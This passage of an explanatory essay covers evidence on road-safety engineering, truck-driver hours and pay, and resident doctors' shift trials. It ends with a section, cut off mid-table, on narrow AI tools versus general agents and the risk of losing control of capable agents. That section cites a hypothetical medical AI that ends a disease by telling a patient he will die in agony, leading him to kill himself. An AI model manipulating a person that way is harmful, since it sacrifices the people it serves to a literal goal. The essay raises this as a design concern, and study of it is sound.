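**fatal crashes after ÷ fatal crashes before = (mean speed after ÷ mean speed before)⁴**

If mean speed falls by 10%, the formula gives 0.9⁴, or 0.656, so fatal crashes fall by about 34%. Physics explains why the effect should be steep, but the exponent of four comes from crash data. In 2009 the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik re-estimated the exponents from more than a hundred studies and found lower ones in towns.

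| Type of crash | Exponent, rural roads and motorways | Effect of a 10% speed cut | Exponent, towns | Effect of a 10% speed cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fatal | 4.1 | 35% fewer | 2.6 | 24% fewer |
| All injury crashes | 1.6 | 16% fewer | 1.2 | 12% fewer |

Nilsson's 34% is therefore about right for rural roads but too high for towns, though Elvik's estimate for fatal crashes in towns is very uncertain. In 2013 Elvik found a better fit with a slightly different curve, in which each km/h has the same proportional effect whatever the starting speed. On that curve, a 10% cut in speed has a larger effect on a fast road because it is a cut of more km/h.

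All these figures refer to the average speed of traffic, which usually falls much less than the speed limit does if an authority changes only the signs.

### Why before-and-after counts mislead

Engineers tend to rebuild a junction after a bad run of crashes. Any bad run is partly due to chance, so the next year is likely to have fewer crashes even if they leave the junction unchanged. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

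Suppose a city has 1,000 identical junctions, each with a long-run average of two injury crashes a year. By chance alone, about 53 of them will have five or more crashes in a given year, and those 53 will average 5.4. If the city then installs something useless at all 53, their average will still go back to two, and the city could wrongly credit the installation with a 63% reduction.

Comparing the redesigned junctions with ones that the city left alone accounts for general trends, such as safer cars. It accounts for regression to the mean only if those other junctions had an equally bad year. The usual remedy, the empirical Bayes method, replaces each junction's earlier count with a weighted average of that count and the number typical of similar junctions. In the invented city, all the weight should go on the typical number, which lowers the estimated reduction from 63% to zero.

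Campaigners often rely on simple counts. *What does success look like with a Vision Zero approach?* (2026), by the Canadian group Vision Zero Kjipuktuk-Halifax, describes a junction that had 47 crashes in just under six years. In 2023 the city gave drivers turning left their own green light, and the group has counted no crashes since. At the old rate there would have been about 22. Regression to the mean can't plausibly explain a drop that large. But nearly three years without even a minor crash at a junction with that record is surprising enough that somebody should check the data.

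### What the controlled studies found

To prevent head-on crashes, Sweden installed central barriers on many rural roads that had looked too narrow for them. It repainted two-lane roads with wide shoulders as three lanes, with the middle lane alternating direction along the road to allow overtaking. A steel cable barrier separates the two directions of traffic and works even if a driver is asleep. In Swedish evaluations, deaths fell by roughly three quarters, and the conversions cost far less than a motorway.

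Roundabouts also reduce crashes. In 2001 Richard Retting, Bhagwant Persaud and colleagues used the empirical Bayes method to study 24 American junctions where a roundabout had replaced stop signs or traffic lights. Crashes fell by 38%, injury crashes by 76%, and fatal or incapacitating crashes by about 90%, though the last figure rests on few cases. Drivers at roundabouts still misjudge gaps, but they collide at low speed and at a shallow angle. Cyclists may not benefit, because Stijn Daniels and colleagues found that injury crashes involving cyclists had risen by 27% at the roundabouts they studied in Flanders.

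Replacing a crossroads with a flyover and slip roads cuts injury crashes by about 57%, according to *The Handbook of Road Safety Measures* by Elvik and colleagues. It is also one of the most expensive changes an engineer can make to a junction.

A 2010 review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, covered 35 studies of speed cameras. Near the cameras, crashes fell by 8% to 49%, and fatal and serious crashes by 11% to 44%. None of the studies was a randomised trial and many were weak, so the reviewers were more confident that cameras help than they were about the size of the effect.

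Lower speed limits work much better with physical changes to the street. Chris Grundy and colleagues found in 2009 that London's 20 mph zones, which have speed humps and similar features, cut casualties by 42% after allowing for the general downward trend. They found no sign that the crashes had moved to neighbouring streets. A 2018 evaluation for the British government covered 20 mph limits that relied mostly on signs. Typical speeds fell by only about 1 mph, and the researchers detected no clear change in crashes in residential areas.

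Engineers can also remove a lane, usually by converting a four-lane road to two lanes with a shared turning lane in the middle. The US Federal Highway Administration reported in 2010 that this cut crashes by 47% at sites in Iowa but by only 19% in California and Washington, where the roads were mostly busier and more suburban. Both estimates used comparison sites and the empirical Bayes method. Because the effect varies this much, a figure from one town may be a poor estimate for another.

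The evidence on narrower lanes is weaker. In 2023, Shima Hamidi and Reid Ewing compared 1,117 stretches of street in seven American cities. On streets with limits of 30 to 35 mph, lanes 9 feet wide had fewer crashes than wider ones. But the study compared existing streets and didn't test the effect of narrowing them, so the streets with narrower lanes may have been safer for other reasons.

### Helsinki's year without a death

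Heinz (2025), in *How Helsinki cut traffic deaths to zero with smart planning*, reported that nobody had died in traffic in the Finnish capital since July 2024. That is a year without a death in a city of almost 690,000 people. (Euronews' *Zero deaths* (2026) credits the whole metropolitan area, with about 1.4 million people, but the count covers only the city.)

Roni Utriainen, a traffic engineer for Helsinki, puts lower speed limits first among the causes. More than half of the city's streets now have a limit of 30 km/h. *Achieving Vision Zero*, a case study published by Transport for London, says Helsinki relies on physical traffic calming on those streets and places its fixed cameras on streets with limits of 40 km/h or more. The city has also narrowed roads, built separate cycle tracks and improved public transport. Utriainen also credits safer cars and better behaviour, so redesign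 does not explain everything.

The best evidence about Helsinki comes from 2004, when the city greatly expanded its 30 km/h streets. The city later found that injury crashes on these streets had fallen by 9% relative to streets where the limit had not changed. Under Elvik's exponent for towns, a 9% fall corresponds to traffic slowing by roughly 8%, or about 3 km/h, which is a normal response to a cut in the limit from 40 to 30 km/h. If traffic had slowed by the full quarter, the predicted fall would be about 29%. After another round of limit cuts in 2019, injury crashes fell by 29% across all streets, but the city warns that the pandemic and a change in record-keeping contributed.

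Helsinki has too few traffic deaths for a single year's count to prove much. The City of Helsinki's *Liikenneonnettomuudet Helsingissä 2020–2022* (2023) lists eight deaths in 2020, six in 2021 and five in 2022. An earlier city report lists seven in 2017, four in 2018 and three in 2019. At the six-year average of 5.5 deaths a year, a year without any would occur only about one time in 250. If the true average had fallen to two, it would occur about one time in seven. So the city has probably become safer, but it also had some luck, and its true average is not zero.

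Helsinki's later record supports this reading. Nasha Niva's *A year without road deaths*, which summarises the Euronews report of July 2026, says that the city had gone another nine months without a fatal crash by the time of filming. The long-run trend supports it more strongly. In the late 1980s, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Helsinki*, about 30 people a year died on the city's streets and nearly 1,000 crashes a year caused injuries, compared with 277 in the year without a death.

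The rest of Finland has not kept up with Helsinki. Statistics Finland's *Statistics on road traffic accidents 2025, December* gives a preliminary count of 180 deaths nationwide, one fewer than the year before. The European Commission puts the rate at 34 deaths per million people, well above Sweden's and level with Germany's. Good trams and 30 km/h streets give a capital options that aren't available on long, dark rural roads, but Sweden's cable barriers show that rural roads can improve too.

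### Vision Zero in American cities

Los Angeles adopted Vision Zero in 2015 and promised to end traffic deaths by 2025. But annual deaths rose by nearly 29% between 2016 and 2023, and pedestrian deaths by roughly 54%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *An audit of L.A.’s program to fix deadly streets* (2025). Deaths fell slightly in 2024, to 304.

The city's transport department, LADOT (2026), says that its treatments reduce crashes, including fatal and severe ones, where it installs them. The department probably chose dangerous places, so regression to the mean may account for some of the reduction. But controlled studies elsewhere have found that similar treatments work, so how much the department built matters more than this possible bias.

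A 2025 presentation by the Los Angeles City Administrative Officer (2025) gives the essential numbers. Just 6% of the city's streets, or about 450 miles, have 65% of its severe and fatal collisions. After more than nine years and $334 million in allocated funds, the city had made over 7,000 individual improvements on those streets, but it had redesigned only 20 miles of them. The effect on the whole city depends on both coverage and quality:

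**citywide reduction = share of serious crashes on rebuilt streets × reduction on those streets**

If those 20 miles are typical of the 450, they had about 3% of the city's severe and fatal collisions. Even a perfect redesign would have reduced the total by only that much, which is too little to detect against normal yearly variation. The 7,000 smaller improvements should have reduced it further. They include 813 crossings where pedestrians get a head start at the lights, a cheap and sensible change that doesn't narrow wide roads or slow fast traffic.

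KPMG's *Vision Zero Program Independent Evaluation Report* (2023), an audit the city commissioned, explains some of the shortfall. The city left about half the actions in its plan unfinished. The steering committee stopped meeting in 2018. In four parts of the budget, including traffic signals and the rebuilding of main roads, between 56% and 73% of the money was not spent. KPMG finished the audit in December 2023, but the city did not release it until April 2025, and the Los Angeles City Council (2025) was still dealing with it that December.

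Other cities had mixed results. KPMG surveyed ten of them and judged that San Francisco, New York and Boston had done best in the United States. Between 2015 and 2021, San Francisco's annual road death rate fell from 4.52 to 3.58 per 100,000 people, while New York's was almost unchanged, going from 2.86 to 2.88. Boston's rose from 3.74 to 4.76 between 2017 and 2021. Deaths rose nationally during the pandemic, so some of these cities might have done worse without Vision Zero.

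New York City had 205 traffic deaths in 2025, the fewest since records began in 1910 and 31% below the level before it adopted Vision Zero in 2014, according to the New York City Department of Transportation's *Traffic Deaths Reach All-time Low* (2026). Deaths had already fallen to 206 by 2018, but they then rose before falling again, so someone judging Vision Zero in 2021 would have reached a very different conclusion. New York also introduced a congestion charge in 2025, but it applies only to part of Manhattan, and the sharpest falls were in the outer boroughs.

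Hoboken, New Jersey, had no traffic deaths in the seven years up to January 2024. At New York's rate, a city of Hoboken's size, about 60,000 people, would have had around 12 deaths in that time, so luck can't be the main explanation. Hoboken extended kerbs, lowered speed limits near schools, and cleared parked cars away from corners so that drivers and pedestrians could see each other. It also started with an advantage, since it covers only about a square mile and has few fast roads.

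### Opposition, cost and state law

In 2017 Los Angeles removed traffic lanes from several main roads around Playa del Rey, a coastal district where people had died in crashes. Commuters who used the roads as a short cut were furious. Some sued, others tried to remove the local councillor from office, and within months the city put the lanes back. The drivers had noticed the delay every morning, but people whose lives the change might have saved had no way of knowing it.

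People in Helsinki argued over lower speed limits too. Deputy mayor Anni Sinnemäki told TfL that the decision to lower the general limit in 2019 was "not an easy one to make". Daniels, the Flemish roundabout researcher, told The Brussels Times, in *Helsinki had zero traffic deaths last year*, that people in Belgium and Scandinavia often protest against such measures. Helsinki differed in that its city board could vote for lower limits and then put them in place.

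American cities often can't install speed cameras or lower speed limits without the state's permission. California did not allow speed cameras until 2023, when a new law let six cities, including Los Angeles, try them. State law also tied speed limits to how fast people already drove. If a city wanted police to enforce a limit by radar, it generally had to set the limit near the speed that 85% of drivers stayed below. If drivers sped up, the city could have to raise the limit, and Los Angeles raised some of its limits for this reason. A 2021 law loosened the rule. New York City also needed the state's permission for its cameras and its default limit of 25 mph, and the state granted it for both.

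Federal, state and local bodies also share control of road design and funding. *When you design roads, that is public health*, in Harvard Public Health, gives this as one reason Vision Zero has struggled in the United States. A city may have to ask a state agency before it can slow traffic on its own most dangerous street. A state or province can also withdraw permission. Toronto had halved its road deaths by 2025, according to Vision Zero Kjipuktuk-Halifax, but Ontario has since restricted the city's bike lanes and, in November 2025, banned speed cameras altogether.

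Money matters less than one might expect. Helsinki spent about €35 million on walking and cycling infrastructure in a year, or roughly €50 per resident, and this was only 13% of its transport investment. Los Angeles budgeted far less per resident for Vision Zero in 2022–23, about $9 each or $35.8 million in total, though the two budgets cover different things. But Los Angeles could not spend all of that money, so a larger grant would not have fixed the problem by itself.

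### How much gets built

A cable barrier or a well-designed roundabout reliably prevents deaths and injuries for decades. The best reason to prefer technology is that so few places build them. Los Angeles would need about two centuries to redesign the rest of its most dangerous streets at the pace it kept between 2015 and 2025. The EU is also behind on its aim to halve road deaths between 2019 and 2030. Deaths had fallen by only 15% by 2025, and the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025* calls the pace insufficient.

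Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* argues that a protected cycle lane would prevent the dilemma some engineers debate, in which a driverless car must either hit a cyclist or swerve into oncoming traffic. Investors have put more than $100 billion into driverless cars, but the article argues that cities should aim for no deaths at all instead of settling for fewer. The cycle lane is the better answer where it exists, but on other streets a cyclist's safety still depends on the person or software driving the car.

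Driverless cars also cover only a small share of driving. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles over several years are less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in one year. But a company can add cars without holding a public meeting about every street, and speed assistance could slow existing traffic without any changes to the streets.

A city can also redesign how quickly it builds. In March 2024 about two thirds of voters in Los Angeles backed Measure HLA, which requires the city to add the safety improvements in its existing street plan whenever it repaves at least an eighth of a mile of a street in that plan. City officials estimated the cost at about $3.1 billion over ten years, which supporters disputed. Under this rule, no one has to win a separate political fight over each street before the city improves it, although the city still has to find the money and do the repaving.

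## What if the fatigue comes from how the work is organised?

Barriers and roundabouts protect people from tired drivers without making the drivers less tired. In long-distance haulage and in hospitals, the way employers schedule and pay for work causes much of the tiredness. Reformers in both fields have tried devices that monitor workers and rules that shorten their shifts. Several of these measures failed to improve safety because they limited hours without reducing the workload.

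### Pay by the mile

Most American long-haul firms pay their drivers by the mile, or by the load at a rate based on distance, according to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024). Federal rules let drivers drive for up to 11 hours, all within 14 hours of starting work, before they must take ten hours off. Fuelling, inspections, loading and waiting at warehouses count towards the 14 hours but usually earn drivers nothing.

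A hypothetical driver averages 55 mph and earns 60 cents a mile. On a good day, his other tasks take three hours and he drives for 11, so he covers 605 miles and earns $363. On a bad day, a warehouse keeps him waiting for four hours and his other tasks take one, which leaves nine hours for driving. He covers 495 miles and earns $297. To make up the difference, he must average 67 mph, or keep driving past his legal hours and hide it.

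The waiting may also make him more dangerous at the end of the day. The National Academies describe a study that used cameras in lorries and found little difference in risk between the eighth and eleventh hours of driving. But when drivers combined several hours of other work with driving up to the 14-hour limit, their risk of a crash, near miss or similar event rose with the total time they had worked.

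In 2014 FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates road haulage, reported that drivers were held beyond the normal two hours at about one stop in ten, for an average of 1.4 extra hours. That averages about eight minutes per stop across all stops, so routine loading takes up much more unpaid time than the delays that drivers complain about. But drivers who haul full loads for hire were nearly five times as likely to be delayed as drivers for companies that move their own goods.

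A warehouse has little reason to hurry when someone else bears the cost of the delay. Haulage firms can charge for waiting, but they may waive the fee when lorries outnumber loads. *Costs and Consequences of Truck Driver Detention* (2024), from the industry's research institute, ATRI, found more delays at firms that relied more on one-off bookings, although the statistical evidence was fairly weak.

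### What happened when the government enforced the hours

Drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made the records easy to falsify. From 18 December 2017, the US government required nearly all long-haul lorries to carry an electronic logging device, which automatically records when the vehicle is moving. The transport department had forecast that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

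Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, tested this forecast with about four million roadside inspections and federal crash records from January 2017 to September 2018. Many large firms already had the devices, so the mandate changed little for them. To account for general trends, the researchers compared the change at small firms with the change at large firms over the same months.

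Drivers obeyed the hours rules much more often after the mandate. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, in MHL News, reports that before the mandate, inspectors found a deliberate violation in 10.6% of inspections of drivers who ran their own single lorry. By the summer of 2018, the figure was 6.0%. However, these drivers' unsafe driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely, rose about 43%, from 248 a week to 356. The increase was 18.6% at firms with two to six lorries and 6.5% at large firms. Weekly crashes rose 11.6% among the single-lorry drivers and hardly changed at large firms.

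These are raw counts, and some of the increase could come from small firms carrying more freight. The researchers adjusted for shipment volume and the number of registered firms, and still found that crashes at small firms had not fallen relative to those at large firms. According to the University of Arkansas, the published estimates for single-lorry firms are 43% fewer hours violations and 26% more unsafe driving violations. Scott and colleagues call this "offense displacement", meaning that people who can no longer break one rule break another instead.

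Steve Bryan, who ran the data firm Vigillo, disputed this in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, saying that speeding violations had fallen dramatically. But he compared the eight months before April 2018, when strict enforcement began, with the eight months after. Drivers had already been using the devices for more than three months of his "before" period. He also looked at the industry as a whole, so his figures could be correct even if small firms behaved as Scott and colleagues describe.

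Other critics told Heavy Duty Trucking that the researchers should have counted fatigue-related crashes. That count would show whether the devices reduced tiredness, but a driver who is less sleepy and more rushed may be no safer. In a federal study of 967 lorry crashes, cited by the National Academies, investigators linked fatigue to 13% of the lorries involved and driving too fast for the conditions to 23%. Suppose fatigue caused 13% of crashes and speed caused a separate 23%. If the devices prevented a quarter of the fatigue crashes, total crashes would fall by about 3%, but a 14% rise in speed-related crashes would cancel that gain.

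There is therefore fairly strong evidence that the mandate did not reduce crashes in its first eight months, and weaker evidence that it increased them. Drivers may have adapted since then.

### Treating the symptom

In *Data Driven*, a book about the surveillance of lorry drivers, Karen Levy argues that the government used technology to enforce a rule without asking why drivers broke it. In Jacobin's (2023) summary of her argument, the problem starts with pay by the mile. She also blames long waits and a shortage of parking, according to FreightWaves' *Book by Cornell professor takes skeptical look at ELDs, surveillance*, and a logging device changes neither. The NTSB cited a parking shortage as a factor in the fatal coach crash at Highland, Illinois.

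The device also makes the limit more rigid. In Next Big Idea Club's *Data Driven*, Levy explains that the device records a violation even if a driver goes only slightly over his time. A driver who has nearly used up his hours and can't find parking may have to choose between breaking the rule and stopping somewhere unsafe.

Levy goes too far when she says that surveillance in trucking "fails as a safety technology". She cites the rise in crashes and deaths after the mandate, but a national trend also reflects traffic, the economy and, from 2020, the pandemic. Even if pay is the underlying problem, an enforceable limit on hours may still be necessary. A driver paid by the hour has less reason to speed but still earns more by working a longer day.

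### Does better pay prevent crashes?

Labour economist Michael Belzer has argued for decades that low pay for truck drivers causes crashes. His best evidence comes from J.B. Hunt, a large haulage firm that raised its drivers' pay by an average of 39% in February 1997. Crashes fell by about half over the following 13-month study period. Severe crashes fell by 75%, according to Land Line's *Higher truck driver pay linked to fewer crashes*.

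J.B. Hunt changed its drivers as well as their pay, which makes the effect of pay hard to isolate. The company had usually hired novices and trained them, but the higher rate attracted experienced drivers, who crash less often whatever they earn. Its policy was also to keep only the safest of its existing drivers. In *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety* (2006), Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer tried to separate these effects by following the drivers who worked there both before and after the rise and adjusting for their experience. Crashes fell among these drivers too, which suggests that pay itself may have helped. But if the company had kept only its safest drivers, that would also make the group's record look good.

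This distinction matters a great deal for public safety, though it may not matter to J.B. Hunt, which had fewer crashes either way. The novices the company stopped hiring may have gone to work for other firms. If the pay rise only moved safe drivers from one company to another, the total number of crashes would stay the same.

Other studies suggest that changing drivers' pay could reduce fatigue. Belzer and Stanley Sedo estimated that drivers on the highest mileage rates worked about 60 hours a week, while those earning 18% less per mile worked about 70. *Safe rates and unpaid labor* (Kudo and Belzer, 2020) found that drivers paid for tasks other than driving worked fewer hours. However, firms that pay for waiting may also plan their routes better. *Truck driver relative pay and motor carrier safety performance* reports fewer crashes at firms based in counties where lorry drivers earn relatively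 well. Another analysis of 2018 data, however, linked higher starting pay to more crashes.

The National Academies reviewed this research for Congress and found no convincing evidence that the method or level of pay causes fatigue. They noted that large firms have fewer crashes than small ones, even though both pay by the mile and large firms lose drivers faster, so management probably matters as well. But they did not rule out an effect of pay. Nearly all long-haul drivers earn piece rates, so researchers have few other drivers to compare them with, and nobody has run a randomised trial.

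### Cameras and driverless lorries

A camera in the cab can detect sleepiness by tracking the driver's eyelids, while a logging device records only hours. In 2017, Michael Fitzharris and colleagues published a study of such cameras in an Australian lorry fleet. At first the system recorded signs of fatigue without alerting anyone. Then it began to alert drivers with a sound and a vibration, and fatigue events fell by 66%. They fell to 95% below the initial level when staff monitoring the system around the clock also reported each event to the company so that a manager could contact the driver.

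So out of every 100 original fatigue events, 34 remained with the alarm alone and five with both the alarm and the manager. The second step made the camera part of a management system, because somebody with authority over the schedule now knew that the driver was exhausted. But the study had no comparison fleet, it counted fatigue events rather than crashes, and one of its authors worked for the camera's manufacturer. A sleepy driver paid by the mile also still loses money when he stops. At the invented driver's rate, an hour's nap costs him $33 unless he can make up the time later.

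Driverless lorries remove the need for a driver to nap, and some autonomous lorries in Texas now run without a backup driver (Mogg, 2026, *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*). By June 2026 Aurora, the developer that works with McLane, had driven 440,000 miles with its autonomous lorries and had an agreement to supply 500 to the haulier Hirschbach (Paxton, 2026, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*). Its manufacturing partner aims to be building them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner, 2026, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*). In August, California issued its first permits to test driverless lorries to Aurora and its rival Kodiak, days after the Teamsters union sued to overturn the rules that allow them (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

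The safety record is still far too short to compare with Waymo's. American articulated lorries are in about 52,000 injury crashes a year, according to the National Academies. They drive roughly 180 billion miles a year, or about 3.5 million miles per injury crash. Human drivers would therefore average about 0.13 injury crashes in 440,000 miles, so even a perfect record over that distance would prove almost nothing about safety.

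That could change quickly. CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese financial report, reports that Aurora plans to have 200 driverless lorries by the end of 2026, earning about $80 million a year at a little over $2 a mile. That implies nearly 40 million miles a year, over which human drivers would have about 11 injury crashes. A large difference in crash rates should show up within a year or two, though the comparison would need to be with human drivers on similar motorways.

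The business is still small. Aurora lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $2 million, and American hauliers run around three million articulated lorries. Most of their drivers will keep waiting at warehouses for years. Aurora also charges by the mile, so delays cost it money too, but its software doesn't get tired. Where people handle the local deliveries, as at McLane, they still have to deal with the loading docks.

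### Four trials of doctors' hours

Researchers have randomly assigned doctors to different working hours, though no one has randomly assigned lorry drivers to different kinds of pay. Medical residents in the United States, who are qualified doctors in specialist training, have traditionally worked some shifts of 24 hours or more.

Christopher Landrigan and colleagues ran the first of these trials in two intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and published the results in 2004. First-year residents alternated between the traditional schedule and one with shifts of no more than about 16 hours. *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession* reports that residents slept 5.8 hours less a week and made 35.9% more serious medical errors on the traditional schedule. The shorter shifts therefore cut serious errors by about 26%.

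In 2011 the body that accredits American residency programmes banned shifts of more than 16 hours for first-year residents. The rule didn't set firm limits on their workload and came with no money for extra staff.

Two large trials tested the new rule. In the FIRST trial, published in 2016, Karl Bilimoria and colleagues randomly assigned 117 surgical training programmes to keep the limits or to allow longer shifts. Both groups kept the 80-hour average working week. Among about 139,000 patients, 9.0% died or had a serious complication under the limits, compared with 9.1% under the flexible rules. Residents with flexible hours were less likely to report leaving in the middle of an operation (7% against 13%). The accrediting body lifted the 16-hour limit in 2017.

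The iCOMPARE trial, published in 2019, did the same with 63 internal medicine programmes. Deaths within 30 days fell from 12.7% to 12.2% in programmes that kept the limits and from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible ones. The researchers concluded from this small difference that flexible hours were not appreciably worse. But the limits gave first-year residents only about 11 more minutes of sleep a day, so the trial was a weak test of whether sleep helps patients. Death rates can also miss much of the harm, because colleagues catch many errors before they kill anyone.

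*Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of ROSTERS, a trial that measured errors directly in six children's intensive care units. Each unit spent eight months on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months on one with shifts of at most 16 hours. Observers followed the residents around the clock, nurses reviewed patient charts, and two doctors who didn't know which schedule was in use classified each suspected error.

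Residents on shorter shifts slept more and did better on alertness tests, but they made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 79.0 on the long shifts. The researchers, who had expected shorter shifts to reduce errors, estimated the increase at 53% after adjusting for differences between hospitals and periods.

| Trial | Setting | Extra sleep per day on shorter shifts | Patients per resident | Result of shorter shifts |
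| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boston, 2004 | Two intensive care units | 50 minutes | About the same | 26% fewer serious errors |
| FIRST, 2016 | 117 surgical programmes | No data | No data | No clear change in deaths or serious complications |
| iCOMPARE, 2019 | 63 internal medicine programmes | 11 minutes | Not held constant | No clear change in deaths |
| ROSTERS, 2020 | Six children's intensive care units | 33 minutes | Up 31% | 53% more serious errors |

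The 16-hour limit looks better in surveys. Residents reported over a third fewer errors in 2014–2017 than in 2002–2007, before the limit, according to Zona Medica's *Study finds that limiting resident-physician work hours improved patient safety outcomes*. But hospitals changed in many other ways between those periods, and the residents were reporting their own errors.

### Where the work went

The most likely reason that the Boston and ROSTERS results differ is staffing. When people work shorter hours, the remaining work has to go somewhere:

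**pace of work = amount of work ÷ (number of people × hours each person works)**

In Boston, residents' hours fell from about 85 a week to 65, but the hospital added a fourth resident to each group of three. Each group's total weekly hours went from about 255 to 260, so each resident could look after about as many patients as before.

In ROSTERS, each hospital decided how to staff the new schedule. Weekly hours fell from 68.4 to 61.9, which alone would have raised the number of patients per resident by about 10%. The actual increase was 31%, from 6.7 to 8.8, so some hospitals must also have increased residents' workloads in other ways. Keeping the workload constant would have required about 31% more residents on duty.

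The differences between the six hospitals fit this explanation. The hospital with the lightest workload at the start had about three-quarters fewer errors on the new schedule, the three with the heaviest workloads all had more errors, and the other two saw no clear difference. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* reports that each resident at one of the six already had ten patients before the change. If workload were irrelevant, the results would line up this neatly only about one time in 60. However, the researchers noticed the pattern afterwards, and looking for patterns among six hospitals can often turn one up by chance.

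Their attempts to correct for workload were inconclusive. Shorter shifts were associated with 46% fewer errors, 26% fewer or 32% more, depending on how they entered workload in the model. Serious errors by other staff rose by about 60%. Subtracting the residents' errors from the totals for whole units leaves about 52 per 1,000 patient-days on the old schedule and 84 on the new one. Overstretched residents may have made everyone else's job harder, or the observers, who knew which schedule was in use, may have recorded more errors on the new one.

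Handovers are the main rival explanation. With shorter shifts, doctors hand patients over more often, and each time they may leave out something important. But handovers increased at all six hospitals, and errors rose at only three. Handovers also increased in the Boston trial, where errors fell. They may still have contributed, but they don't explain the differences between hospitals as well as workload does.

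The same formula describes what probably happened to the lorry drivers. The logging mandate cut the hours some of them could work, but customers still wanted the same deliveries and drivers still needed the same income. One-lorry firms could not add another driver, so drivers worked faster. A new device and a new rota had similar effects because each shortened people's hours without changing how much they had to do.

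### Redesigning the handover

If shorter shifts require more handovers, hospitals can make each handover safer. The I-PASS programme gives doctors a fixed order for handing over a patient. They state how ill the patient is, summarise the case, list what needs doing and explain what to do if things go wrong. The doctor taking over then repeats the main points, so either doctor can catch a misunderstanding. The programme also includes training, a matching written document, and supervisors who watch handovers and give feedback.

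Amy Starmer, Landrigan and colleagues tested the handover programme in nine children's hospitals and published the results in 2014. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Injuries caused by errors fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4, so doctors didn't lose time with patients.

The study compared hospitals before and after the change and did not randomise them, so other improvements could explain some of the gain. Errors fell significantly in only six of the nine hospitals. But unpreventable injuries stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that the patients were healthier or the reviewers more lenient. I-PASS is an administrative control, a type near the bottom of NIOSH's hierarchy, but it did more for patients than many technically better remedies because hospitals never install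 those.

### Changing the workload as well as the rule

The hospital redesigns that succeeded made the remaining work manageable. Boston paid for another doctor, and I-PASS improved the step where information gets lost, without noticeably adding to anyone's workload. Bringing in a manager who could act on the alarm had a similar effect in the Australian camera system.

For lorry drivers, the equivalent would be to reduce the waiting. The government has mostly tried to make the hours rules more flexible instead. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Secretary Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering for American Truckers* (2026) describes a measure that lets drivers pause the 14-hour clock for between 30 minutes and three hours. This removes some of the pressure to speed after a long wait. But the wait is still unpaid, and a driver who pauses for three hours could be at the wheel 17 hours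 after he started work. If he can't sleep during the pause, the rule may reduce speeding but increase fatigue. FMCSA loosened the rules similarly in 2020. CCJ's *FMCSA stops short of saying 2020 HOS changes caused more crashes* reports that the agency's first review found crashes and deaths mostly flat, but that the pandemic made the comparison unreliable.

Many large firms avoid much of the waiting. Their drivers leave an empty trailer for warehouse staff to load and drive away with a full one. Scott and colleagues point out that small firms can't afford spare trailers at every customer's site, so their drivers have to wait. A shared pool of trailers might solve this, and so might a waiting fee that the warehouse can't negotiate away. Either would be fairly easy to test by introducing it at randomly chosen warehouses and comparing drivers' hours, speeds and sleep with those at other warehouses.

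## Should developers build narrow tools rather than general agents?

Automatic emergency braking and the fatigue cameras in the Australian lorries each do one job. The leading AI companies are working on general agents, which can take on many kinds of work. Since 2012, some researchers have argued that developers should build tools instead, mostly because they fear that people could lose control of very capable agents. Critics reply that agents will beat tools at most of the work that customers pay for. Road safety offers good evidence for narrow machines where a task has clear limits, or where somebody can create those limits by changing the surroundings. That evidence is much less useful for a task like investigating a crime, because nobody knows at the start what it will involve.

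### Machines that advise

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). The institute studied the danger that a superintelligent machine would pursue a badly chosen goal, and Karnofsky thought it had overlooked a less dangerous design. Both kinds of system calculate which action would best achieve some goal. An agent then takes that action, while a "tool AI" only shows the user the action, its likely effects and some alternatives. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which works out the fastest route and leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it.

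A system that only gives answers can still use them to act on people. In *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a discussion of Karnofsky's essay, one contributor imagined a medical AI that gets rid of a disease by telling the patient that he will soon die in agony. The patient then kills himself, which ends the disease with no treatment costs. The reply was that a true tool would work out the answer separately from how to present it, so it would have no reason to choose words for their effect on the patient.

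Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, took the idea further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI could become better than people at every task without any single system doing them all. He called the alternative "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. One might propose designs for a bridge while others looked for flaws or estimated the cost, and people could check what passed between them. A new task would need a new service, but developing services would itself be a service that AI could largely automate.

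Drexler's picture has only partly held up. Companies do sell AI by the task, and a lot of software uses a model for one bounded step, but many of these services now run on the same few general models.

### Autonomy, generality and capability

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) worries about AI systems that combine three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (the range of tasks a system can do) and capability (how well it does them). He would let developers build systems with one of these properties fairly freely, but would place much closer controls on systems with two. He argues that nobody should build a system with all three at a high level until they can guarantee it is safe.

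Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Its *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) applies the idea by assigning each system a risk tier based on how many of the properties it has to a high degree.

| System | Autonomous? | General? | Expert-level? | Tier |
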